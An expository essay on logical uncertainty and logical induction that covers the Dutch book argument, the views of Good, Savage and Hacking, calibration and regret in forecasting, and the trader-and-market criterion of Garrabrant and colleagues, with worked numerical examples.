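# Logical induction and bounded rational inductive agents: learning judged by performance as well as coherence

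## Why ordinary probability cannot express doubt about mathematics

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a criterion for such probabilities and an algorithm that meets it. A logical inductor is any procedure that meets this criterion. A bounded rational inductive agent is a related procedure that makes choices and estimates what each choice will earn. Both theories drop standard probability's assumption that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. That assumption causes problems even for a question as simple as the value of one digit of π.

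### Two ways to be unsure

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program that the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because a coin toss he did not see fixed the input. This is empirical uncertainty, and he cannot resolve it by thought alone. Or he may know everything about the machine and still be unsure, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even and he has not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a statement that logic already makes true or false but that the reasoner has not worked out. He could resolve it by thinking, without observing anything more about the world.

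This second sort of doubt comes in degrees, and some degrees are better than others. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π, which is far beyond present computing power. Most people would give each of the ten candidates a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random. Similarly, a mathematician who has not yet tried any divisors of a very large number N will use the prime number theorem to put the probability that N is prime at about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230, which seems a much better answer than 1 in 2, even though the number is either prime or not.

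### From implication to certainty

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of deduction. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms by the rules. A sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem, and independent if neither it nor its negation is a theorem. Gödel showed that "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of Peano arithmetic, provided that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. Claims about particular digits of π are never independent, because a finite calculation settles each of them. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is a theorem, is refutable or is independent.

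Standard probability theory requires a reasoner's probabilities to be coherent. Yuan states coherence for sentences as three rules:

1. A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
2. Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
3. For any A and B, Pr(B) = Pr(B and A) + Pr(B and not A).

These rules imply that a statement can never be more probable than anything it implies. Suppose that A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the second rule gives Pr(B and A) = Pr(A). Substituting this into the third rule gives Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). This is what one would want in everyday cases. For example, heavy rain cannot be more probable than rain.

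Let A be the claim that 1+1=2, and let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose B is true, and therefore a theorem. In logic, "A implies B" means only that A is not true while B is false, so it is a theorem too. A coherent reasoner must then have Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), which means being at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If B is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that its probability must be 0, so a coherent reasoner can't give the natural answer of 1/10 in either case.

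The argument does not depend on linking the digit to a fact as unrelated as 1+1=2. The axioms and the definition of π lead to the digit through a long chain of small, ordinary implications. The inequality applies to each one, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms and the definition must already be certain of the digit, without taking any time to work through the chain. This is logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

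Probability theory does allow doubt about independent sentences. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, the coherent assignments that give every axiom probability 1 are exactly those that come from a probability distribution over the theory's models, the complete mathematical worlds in which its axioms hold. An independent sentence is true in some models and false in others, so it can have a probability such as 0.3. A theorem is true in every model, so its probability must be 1. A coherent reasoner can therefore be uncertain about which model is the real one, but not about anything that is the same in all of them, such as the digits of π.

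### What a proof can teach a Bayesian

The same gap opens when the reasoner learns something. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses or possible worlds, fixed before any evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says how evidence E changes the probability of a hypothesis H:

Pr(H given E) = Pr(E given H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed gives heads a probability of 0.75. A two-headed coin always lands heads, so if the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is two-headed from 0.5 to 1 × 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. But if the evidence E is a theorem, Pr(E) and Pr(E given H) are both 1 for any hypothesis H, so seeing a proof of E leaves a Bayesian's Pr(H) unchanged.

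An independent sentence can still serve as evidence. Yuan gives the example of a reasoner who starts from Peano arithmetic, comes to believe that it is consistent, and so discards the models in which it is inconsistent. This is very different from a person changing her mind because she has computed more digits.

Yet people do reason about mathematics in a roughly Bayesian way. In a comment under Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who is 50 per cent confident in a formula they have worked out for the curved surface of a truncated cone. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. Corfield sets the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this check at 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. This calculation seems sensible, but a coherent reasoner could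 never carry it out, because whether the formula is right and whether it passes the check are both matters of logic, and each would have had probability 0 or 1 from the start.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of the rules of coherence comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in work published in the 1930s. They treated a probability as a price: someone who gives a sentence probability 0.6 is willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that the person would accept individually but that together lose them money whatever happens.

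Suppose a man assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. A bookie sells him a ticket on each outcome, for 60 cents and 50 cents, and the winning ticket pays 1 dollar. The man spends 1.10 dollars and gets 1 dollar back, so he loses 10 cents whatever the weather. The bookie can do this without a forecast, just by noticing that the two prices add up to more than 1 dollar.

With mathematical statements, a bookie can profit from knowing a little more logic than the customer. William Thurston's geometrization conjecture, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, includes the older Poincaré conjecture as a special case. Suppose that, before either had been proved, a mathematician who hasn't noticed the connection prices geometrization at 60 cents and Poincaré at 40. A bookie who knows the implication sells her a geometrization ticket, buys a Poincaré ticket from her,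 and starts 20 cents ahead.

| Geometrization | Poincaré | Bookie pays | Bookie collects | Bookie's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | $1 | $1 | +$0.20 |
| false | true | $0 | $1 | +$1.20 |
| false | false | $0 | $0 | +$0.20 |
| true | false | $1 | $0 | −$0.80 |

The bookie loses only in the last row, which cannot happen. The mathematician took the bets because she did not know it was impossible.

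Suppose a customer sets a price of 10 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if it is a 7 and gains 90 cents, or sells the ticket if it is not and keeps the 10 cents. The customer is certain to lose, because the digit is the same in every possible world. No limited reasoner can avoid such losses for good. Undecidability theorems from the 1930s rule out any computer program that gives 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every refutable sentence, so a limited reasoner must either set an intermediate price on some sentence that a longer calculation would settle, or use only prices of 0 and 1 and sometimes get one wrong.

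It is far from clear that this shows the limited reasoner to be irrational. Nobody would call a racegoer irrational for losing a bet to a better-informed man who knew that the favourite was lame. In the rain example, the loss did show irrationality, because the bookie used nothing that his customer lacked. In the geometrization example, he used a fact that she did not have, so the loss counts against her rationality only if everyone is supposed to have all the logical facts already. The Dutch book argument therefore assumes logical omniscience and cannot be used to support it. Yuan concludes that safety from every such bookie is much too strong a requirement for a reasoner who is not omniscient. Logical induction keeps the bookie but restricts him to strategies that a computer can produce efficiently.

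### Good, Savage and Hacking

The problem predates all of this work. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considers the proposition that the millionth digit of π is a 7. By the theorems of his system, its probability is either 1 or 0. Since nobody had calculated the digit, he found it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to say the probability was about 1/10, but he admitted that his theory, like most others, forbade this.

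Good, a British statistician, also traced the problem to his fourth axiom, A4, which says that logically equivalent propositions have the same probability. He had already warned when introducing it that it was not entirely obvious as a claim about reasonable belief. His replacement, A4′, requires the probabilities to be equal only if "you" (the book's technical term for whoever holds the beliefs) have *seen* that the propositions are equivalent. He thought that the rest of the theory could be developed much as before, except that its judgments would apply at a particular time. A set of beliefs that leads to a contradiction would be unreasonable *now*, rather than unreasonable without qualification, and a theorem would get probability 1 once "you" had proved it.

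He thought this mattered in practice. He noted that chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by treating a proposition as true because it is very likely. A common example is assuming that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together.

A4′ permits a probability of 1/10 but does not favor it. Someone who has not yet calculated the digit could equally well assign 99/100 without violating any axiom. This probably would not have troubled Good, since he saw judgments as the raw material of the theory, which serves to enlarge a body of beliefs and check it for contradictions. He had given up on unique answers to empirical questions too. Still, the theory does not explain why 1/10 is the sensible bet.

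Leonard Jimmie Savage, the American statistician whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave personal probability its standard axioms, approached the problem through decisions. His paper *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* grew out of a symposium in Chicago in May 1967. Sono (園, 2001), in *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*, quotes it at length with a commentary in Japanese. Savage meant his theory as a norm by which a person can "police his own potential decisions for incoherency". To follow this norm, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

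Good objected that he could not state a sensible probability within his theory, whereas Savage objected that following his own theory would waste effort. Savage did not propose a weaker axiom. He asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that trying to do so would lead to paradox. One possible reason for his suspicion is that deciding whether a calculation is worth the effort also takes effort. He saw such difficulties as signs that his theory could be improved, not as evidence for rival accounts of probability.

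The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed Savage's remark about the remote digit in a paper for the same symposium, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, since reissued as Hacking (2012). His repair, which resembles Good's, replaces the standard theory's logical possibility with what is possible as far as a given person knows. Garrabrant and colleagues class it among the proposals that relax the condition Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until someone has proved that A implies B. On this view, which seems right but incomplete, the mathematician's prices of 60 and 40 cents for the two conjectures were acceptable when she set them and became unacceptable when she learned of the implication.

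Constraining beliefs only from the moment of proof is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two claims about a program: that it outputs 0 on the input 7, and that it outputs 1 on the same input. A reasoner could hold both claims at 100 per cent until the program finished running, and then switch to the correct values. Even Gaifman's 1964 formal requirement that beliefs become coherent in the limit of infinite thought would allow this. It would also allow a reasoner to be almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9.

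In other cases the right probability is harder to name. Yitang Zhang proved in a 2014 paper that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues report that this tempted them to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, and they ask by how much. The conjecture implies Zhang's theorem, so coherence requires that it be no more probable than the theorem. But the theorem, once proved, has probability 1, so any probability for the conjecture meets this requirement. Good, Savage and Hacking also left open the question of which probabilities are reasonable before a proof arrives.

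## Judging a forecaster by its prior or by its record

Suppose a forecaster starts beyond the known digits of π and, before seeing each new digit, gives the probability that it is a 7. A coherent forecaster would have to answer 0 or 1 every time. But we can also compare the forecasts with the digits once they are known. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, answering 1/10 every time fits the results better than answering 99/100, which even Good's weakened axiom would allow. This test uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it applies in the same way to digits, weather and dice.

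### The Bayesian standard and the performance standard

The Bayesian standard requires a forecaster to be coherent and to perform well on average, with outcomes weighted by the forecaster's own prior. Reporting the probabilities that follow from the prior satisfies both requirements, since those probabilities are coherent and no other method has a better expected score under that prior, on any scoring rule that rewards honest reporting. But a sequence of outcomes to which the prior gives almost no weight barely affects the average, so the forecaster can do terribly on it and still meet the standard. In a comment printed with Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on all odd-numbered days and stay dry on all even-numbered ones. Her beliefs are coherent, but Kadane expected that something she had given probability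 zero would soon happen.

The performance standard requires a guarantee that holds on every sequence of outcomes, even when an opponent chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, grant that Bayesian methods are optimal in numerous situations, but they point out that these methods lose much of their appeal if the prior is wrong, and that a method with worst-case protection might then be preferable. No method can guarantee accurate forecasts on every sequence, because the opponent could choose each day's weather by tossing a coin. The guarantees are therefore more modest, such as a limit on the mismatch between forecasts and observed frequencies, or on the forecaster's shortfall against a given set of rivals.

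This standard is frequentist in that it uses the frequencies that actually occur and does not average over a prior. It is still quite different from the error rates of classical statistics. A classical test at the 5 per cent level has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, where the chance is calculated from the hypothesis and refers to imagined repetitions of the experiment. A performance guarantee applies to the one sequence that actually occurs, without assuming any probabilities for the outcomes. Dawid made a similar point about calibration, which resembles the frequency definition of probability but does not need repeated trials under constant conditions.

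### Calibration and regret

A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on about 30 per cent of the days for which it gave rain a probability of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other probability it used. Let n(p) be the number of days, out of T, on which the forecast was p, and let m(p) be the number of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is

C = Σ |m(p) − p × n(p)|

where the sum runs over all the forecasts used. Someone who gives 30 per cent on 100 days, 40 of which turn out wet, adds |40 − 30| = 10 to the error. The forecaster is calibrated in the long run if C/T shrinks to zero.

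Calibration makes a forecast useful to people who don't know the forecaster. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who lands in a new city and hears the chance of rain. If the forecasts there are calibrated, he can unpack his umbrella whenever the chance is above 70 per cent, without first studying the local forecaster's habits.

Good calibration is not much evidence of expertise. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 before each dry one, while the other always gives 50 per cent. Both have a calibration error of zero. Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

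Regret brings in rivals directly. Suppose that N experts each make a forecast in every round, and that each forecast then incurs a loss between 0 and 1. If L is the learner's total loss over T rounds and L₁, …, L_N are the totals of the experts, the learner's regret is

R = L − min(L₁, …, L_N)

The usual way to keep regret low is to give every expert a weight, starting with equal weights of 1, and to forecast with the weighted average. After each round the learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate fixed in advance, so an expert that keeps doing badly soon has almost no influence. Provided that the loss is convex (the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the losses), the regret satisfies

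R ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

whatever the experts predict and whatever happens. The best choice of η turns this into √((T/2) ln N). *MetaCURL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, takes the result from the standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi.

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the bound is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107. The learner's total loss is therefore at most about 107 more than the best expert's, or 0.011 a round, even though nobody knew in advance which expert would be best. With a million experts, the bound would be only 0.026 a round, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of experts.

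The proof tracks the experts' total weight, which starts at N. By Hoeffding's lemma, a round in which the learner's loss is ℓ multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds the total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the best expert's weight, which is e raised to −η times that expert's total loss. Combining these two limits and taking logarithms gives the bound. Choosing the best η requires knowing T, but a rate that falls over time works without it. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for that case, or about 152 in the example.

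Bayes' rule is a special case of this method, in which η is 1 and an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Multiplying a weight by e^(−loss) then means multiplying it by that probability, which is what Bayes' rule does to a prior over hypotheses. This loss can exceed 1, so it needs its own bound. The learner's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so it is at least w times the probability given by any expert with prior weight w. The learner's total loss is then at most ln(1/w) higher than that expert's, however long the sequence. For ten experts with equal weights, this is about 2.3. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) uses a more general form of this bound. So a prior can come with a guarantee on every sequence, but the guarantee is only as good as the best hypothesis the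 prior includes.

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid asked what a coherent forecaster must believe about its own calibration. Each day, his forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing all earlier outcomes. A critic chooses a set of days to check, using any rule that doesn't require knowing a day's outcome before deciding whether to include it. The critic may pick days with forecasts near 30 per cent, or days that follow a wet one. Dawid proved that if the chosen set is infinite, then with probability 1 under the forecaster's own prior, the difference between the proportion of rainy days in the set and the average forecast for those days tends to zero.

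The forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. Under its own prior, the expected error (the outcome minus the forecast) is therefore zero every day, whatever has happened before. From the forecaster's point of view, its errors are like winnings in a fair game with small stakes, where the average tends to zero. This argument uses no facts about the real weather, so it holds equally for a forecaster with absurd beliefs.

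No evidence can reduce a coherent forecaster's confidence that she is well calibrated. Suppose that each evening she names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding. After several years, the maximum has exceeded her figure on 80 per cent of days. Her prior treats these events as independent, each with probability 1/2, so she has to regard the record as an extraordinary fluke. If she starts adding two degrees to her guesses because they have been too low, she is incoherent. Dawid thought that a sensible forecaster should nevertheless make some such correction, and treat his own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a computer system.

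Dawid saw this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence. He wanted to keep some form of what Dennis Lindley had called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen, and long-run miscalibration might well happen. Kadane replied that no finite record determines a limit, and that the prior already includes a response to every possible record, so the forecaster has no reason to change anything now. This reply is formally correct, but it depends on having a prior that covers every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and Kadane himself called the task of stating one "beyond human possibility as a practical matter".

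A prior that was calibrated on every sequence would avoid this problem, because there would be no failures to ignore. Dawid considered such a prior "doubtful, although not impossible".

### The diagonal argument

No deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) proved this in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, and Dawid published another version of the argument alongside it. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, illustrates the argument with snow. Suppose that a forecaster follows a deterministic rule, so that past outcomes determine each day's forecast. An opponent who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance, then make it snow if the forecast is below 0.5 and keep the day dry otherwise, which leaves the forecaster miscalibrated.

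It snowed on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no day with a forecast of 0.5 or more. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast differs from the frequency of snow by at least 0.5. The forecaster therefore fails even a crude calibration test with only two categories. Oakes's opponent is slightly less extreme. Whenever the forecast is x, he makes it rain with some fixed probability other than x, so the frequency of rain on those days does not converge to x.

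The argument is called diagonal because it resembles Cantor's proof that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The opponent is only a way of describing the sequence, which exists whether or not anyone chooses it. If the forecaster is a computer program with exact outputs, a slightly longer program can compute the sequence that defeats it. Logic alone then determines each outcome, so the forecaster's doubt about it is logical uncertainty.

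Belot went further and argued that such failures are the normal case. He considered two players who take turns extending a sequence of snowy and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the forecaster miscalibrated on the finished sequence by adding, at every turn, a long enough run of days chosen to spoil its calibration. Topologists call a property typical when the second player can always secure it in this way. By Dawid's theorem, a Bayesian forecaster gives these typical sequences a total probability of zero, and Belot questioned whether rationality could require such certainty.

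This sense of "typical" probably should not carry too much weight, and the diagonal argument is damaging enough without it. By the same definition, a typical sequence has no long-run frequency of snow, yet a fair coin produces a sequence with a long-run frequency of heads with probability 1.

### Randomised forecasts

The opponent's strategy depends on knowing the forecast before he chooses the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster pick its forecast at random, for example announcing 70 per cent with probability 1/3 and 50 per cent with probability 2/3. The opponent may know these probabilities and the whole history, but he must choose the weather before he learns which forecast was drawn. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can then bring its stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the opponent does.

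Surprisingly, a forecaster can be well calibrated without any knowledge of the weather. It can do so by making today's errors offset past ones, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10 per cent. For each forecast p, it keeps a tally of m(p) − p × n(p), the number of rainy days on which it gave that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. The tally for 0 per cent can never be negative, and the tally for 100 per cent can never be positive. So either some forecast has a tally of exactly zero, and the forecaster can use it, or the tally is positive for one forecast and negative for the next one up.

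Say the tally is +3 at 40 per cent and −2 at 50 per cent. The forecaster announces 40 per cent with probability 2/5 and 50 per cent with probability 3/5. To see whether the record is likely to get worse, multiply the day's error by the existing tally for the chosen forecast, and average over the draw:

- If it rains, the result is 2/5 × 3 × 0.6 − 3/5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.12.
- If it stays dry, the result is −2/5 × 3 × 0.4 + 3/5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.12.

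The opponent gets the same small number in both cases, so his choice of weather gains him nothing on this measure. A finer grid of forecasts would make the number even smaller.

Foster and Hart admit that "forecasting" is a misnomer for this procedure and suggest "backcasting", since it repairs the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. We learn little from a forecaster passing the calibration test if it can do so while knowing nothing about the weather, and this seems the most serious objection to using calibration alone as a standard. The natural remedy is to add other tests, such as checking calibration separately on days after rain or measuring regret against good competing forecasters.

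### Deterministic forecasts and continuous tests

A forecaster who has to publish forecasts can't easily keep a random draw secret until the weather is settled. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) removed the need for a random draw by changing the test. The ordinary test counts a day fully if its forecast p lies within some range and ignores it otherwise. Their tests instead give each day a weight w(p) between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with p, and the average of w(p) × (outcome − p) must tend to zero for every such w. They called this weak calibration and proved that a deterministic rule can achieve it on every sequence of outcomes.

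Anyone who hears the published forecasts can then round them at random to get ordinary calibration, to within a small error. Given a forecast of 0.8606, for instance, a listener would use 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. The opponent therefore cannot spoil the listener's calibration, even by knowing the published forecast almost exactly.

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first version 2005) reached a similar result through betting. Its gambler treats the forecasts as prices, as the bookie did in the Dutch book argument. If the forecasts are the true probabilities of the outcomes, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence against the forecasts at the 5 per cent significance level. Vovk and his colleagues instead used the gambler to look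 for forecasts on which he could never make money, whatever the outcomes.

Each day, before the forecaster sets a price, the gambler announces S(p), the number of tickets he would buy at each possible price p, with negative values for selling. A ticket pays 1 dollar if it rains, so his profit is S(p) × (1 − p) if it rains and −S(p) × p if it does not. If S is continuous and is positive at some prices and negative at others, it must be zero somewhere in between. The forecaster chooses a price where S(p) = 0, and the gambler makes no bet. If S is positive at every price, the forecaster sets p = 1, and the gambler pays a dollar for tickets that can never be worth more. If S is negative at every price, the forecaster sets p = 0, and the gambler gives tickets away. So he cannot gain on any day, whether or not it rains. A rule that raised the price when the gambler bought and lowered it when he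 sold, within the limits of 0 and 1, would leave the chosen price unchanged, so that price is a fixed point of the rule. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same kind of fixed point to set a logical inductor's prices.

One gambler can apply many tests at once, because he can split his money between several continuous strategies and their combined demand is still continuous. But the forecasts are only as good as the strategies he uses. Vovk and colleagues first tried a gambler who bets only that the overall average forecast is too high or too low. The forecaster defeats him with forecasts of only 0 and 1. The total of these forecasts stays within 1 of the number of rainy days, but they are useless for planning. When the gambler instead has separate strategies for forecasts near each possible value, the forecaster has to be calibrated.

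They also ran a version of the method on artificial data. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the proportion of ones seen so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the new method's forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again during a final run of 1,000 ones, with a curious pause around 0.5.

Against the opponent in the diagonal argument, such a forecaster makes forecasts that approach 0.5. It still snows whenever the forecast is slightly below 0.5 and never when it is slightly above. A test with a sharp cutoff at 0.5 detects this, but a continuous test does not, because it weights forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 almost equally, and snow falls on about half of the days.

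The restriction to continuous tests matters in practice for someone who always acts on a forecast of 0.5 or more and never on anything less. On the diagonal sequence this person would be wrong every day. Foster and Hart answer that people who are close to indifferent lose little by randomising, so their behaviour can change smoothly around the threshold. Such people, they say, need only continuous calibration.

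### How quickly the error can shrink

For ordinary calibration with randomised forecasts, nobody yet knows the best possible rate. Foster and Vohra's work gave an error C of order T^(2/3), which remained the best known bound for more than two decades. Zhang explains one way to reach it in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026). If the forecaster uses a grid of m possible forecasts, correcting past errors leaves an error of order √(mT), and rounding to the grid adds another of order T/m. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the first error, because the record is divided among more forecasts. The two errors balance when m is about T^(1/3), where each is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds would need a grid of 100 forecasts and give an error of around 10,000, or 0.01 a round.

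Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, were the first to improve on this, though they did not specify how much they lowered the exponent. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, obtained an explicit bound of T^0.662942288. Dagan and colleagues also proved that an opponent can force an error of order T^0.54389, even if he has to fix the whole sequence in advance. For a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the upper bound is about 9,500 and the lower bound about 1,830, so the gap is still large.

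Dai and Fishelson's proof begins with a forecaster who knows the opponent's probability of rain for the next day, then uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that some randomised strategy does as well without this information. The theorem does not give a quick way to find that strategy, so the proof does not provide an efficient forecasting algorithm. Zhang's algorithm runs in polynomial time and also beats T^(2/3), though by an unspecified amount.

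Ordinary calibration error can be very sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. If it rains on half of T days and the forecast is always 0.5, the error is zero. But if the forecasts differ from 0.5 by tiny amounts, all different, each day forms its own category and the error jumps to about T/2. Smooth calibration error uses only continuous tests, whose weights change gradually with the forecast. Earlier work had given forecasters with a smooth error of order √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) shows that no forecaster can guarantee a lower order, so the best rate is now known up to a constant factor. One of the earlier forecasters is deterministic, and changing its forecasts by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. Over a million days, that averages at most about 0.002 a day.

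Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on a smooth error of order √T. The opponent in their proof decides whether it rains by tossing a biased coin. When rain has so far exceeded the forecasts, he makes rain more likely than not, and when it has fallen short, he makes it less likely than not. A fair coin would not be enough for the proof. The number of heads in T fair tosses typically differs from T/2 by something of order √T, but a forecaster can keep the smooth error far below √T by shading its forecasts slightly to cancel past errors.

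To cancel an excess of rain, the forecaster must then forecast above a true probability that is already over 0.5, and to cancel a shortfall, it must forecast below one that is already under 0.5. Its high forecasts are therefore too high and its low ones too low, which a continuous test detects. If the forecaster does not compensate, the excess or shortfall tends to grow. Once it reaches √T/3, the opponent stops tossing and repeats the same weather until the end, so the forecaster can never reduce the excess or shortfall.

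## The logical induction criterion

A weather forecast can be checked within a day, but a mathematical statement may take years to prove, and an independent one can never be proved or disproved. Judging probabilities on mathematical statements by their record therefore requires a way to value bets that are still open. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a stock market, where trading strategies buy and sell shares in the statements. Roughly, the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

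### Proofs and prices

Mathematical knowledge enters the market through a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases proved sentences day by day. By day n it has released a finite set Dₙ, which includes all the earlier sets. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof at most n characters long. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The process may be extremely slow, but a good reasoner should ideally form sensible opinions about a sentence long before its proof appears.

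A market is a computable sequence of daily price lists in which every sentence has a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 75 cents on day n therefore means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 0.75 on that day. The reasoner must buy or sell at this price whenever a trader wants to trade.

The prices form a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues want the reasoner to write every price down because it is otherwise hard to say what she already knows. Most people know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to count before saying whether a sum of sixteen ones is even. Each cell records what the reasoner has concluded by a given day, not what she could conclude with more time.

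### Plausible worlds

The digits of π are the same in every possible world that the Dutch book argument considers, so those worlds don't help in valuing bets on the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use a larger set of worlds, including some contradictory ones, and remove worlds from it as proofs become available.

A world here is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules of Boolean logic for "not", "and", "or" and "if" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. For example, in a plausible world, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, and a sentence and its negation have opposite values.

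Boolean logic doesn't depend on what the basic sentences mean. In a plausible world, the 87,653rd digit of π can be both a 7 and a 3 until the deductive process releases something that rules this out. Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) can also be true while "100 is the sum of two primes" is false. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the basic sentences were simply numbered, the process would reveal only facts such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

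Such a weak notion of consistency is useful because a computer can check it for any finite list of sentences by searching through the possible combinations of true and false. A limited reasoner cannot tell in general whether a world agrees with everything Peano arithmetic proves. In the standard example, though, the worlds that are eventually ruled out are exactly those that contradict Peano arithmetic.

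### Traders and their net worth

A trader is a strategy that lists some sentences each day and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy. A negative number means a sale. The formulas can use prices from that day and earlier days. For example, if the formula is max(0, a − b), where a is the price of one sentence on day 6 and b is the price of another on day 7, the trader buys 0.3 shares when a is 0.5 and b is 0.2.

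A trader can profit without judging whether a sentence is true. One example trader in the paper buys shares in either a sentence or its double negation, whichever is cheaper, and sells shares in the other, in an amount equal to the difference in price. The two shares have the same value in every plausible world, so the trader profits from any difference.

Let Tᵢ(φ) be the number of shares in the sentence φ that the trader buys on day i, and let Pᵢ(φ) be the price. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in the world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth in W after day n is

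V(n, W) = Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

where the sum runs over all days i up to n and all sentences φ. Each term is the profit on one purchase or sale if W turns out to be right.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader whose trades reflect basic arithmetic and some doubt about Goldbach's conjecture. It buys 4 shares in "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares in "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells 1 share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trades cost a net $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. If the deductive process has released nothing relevant, there are four possible cases.

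| "1+1=2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | +$0.53 |
| true | false | +$1.53 |
| false | true | −$6.47 |
| false | false | −$5.47 |

When the process releases "1+1=2", the last two rows disappear. The trader is then ahead in every plausible world, although Goldbach's conjecture is still open.

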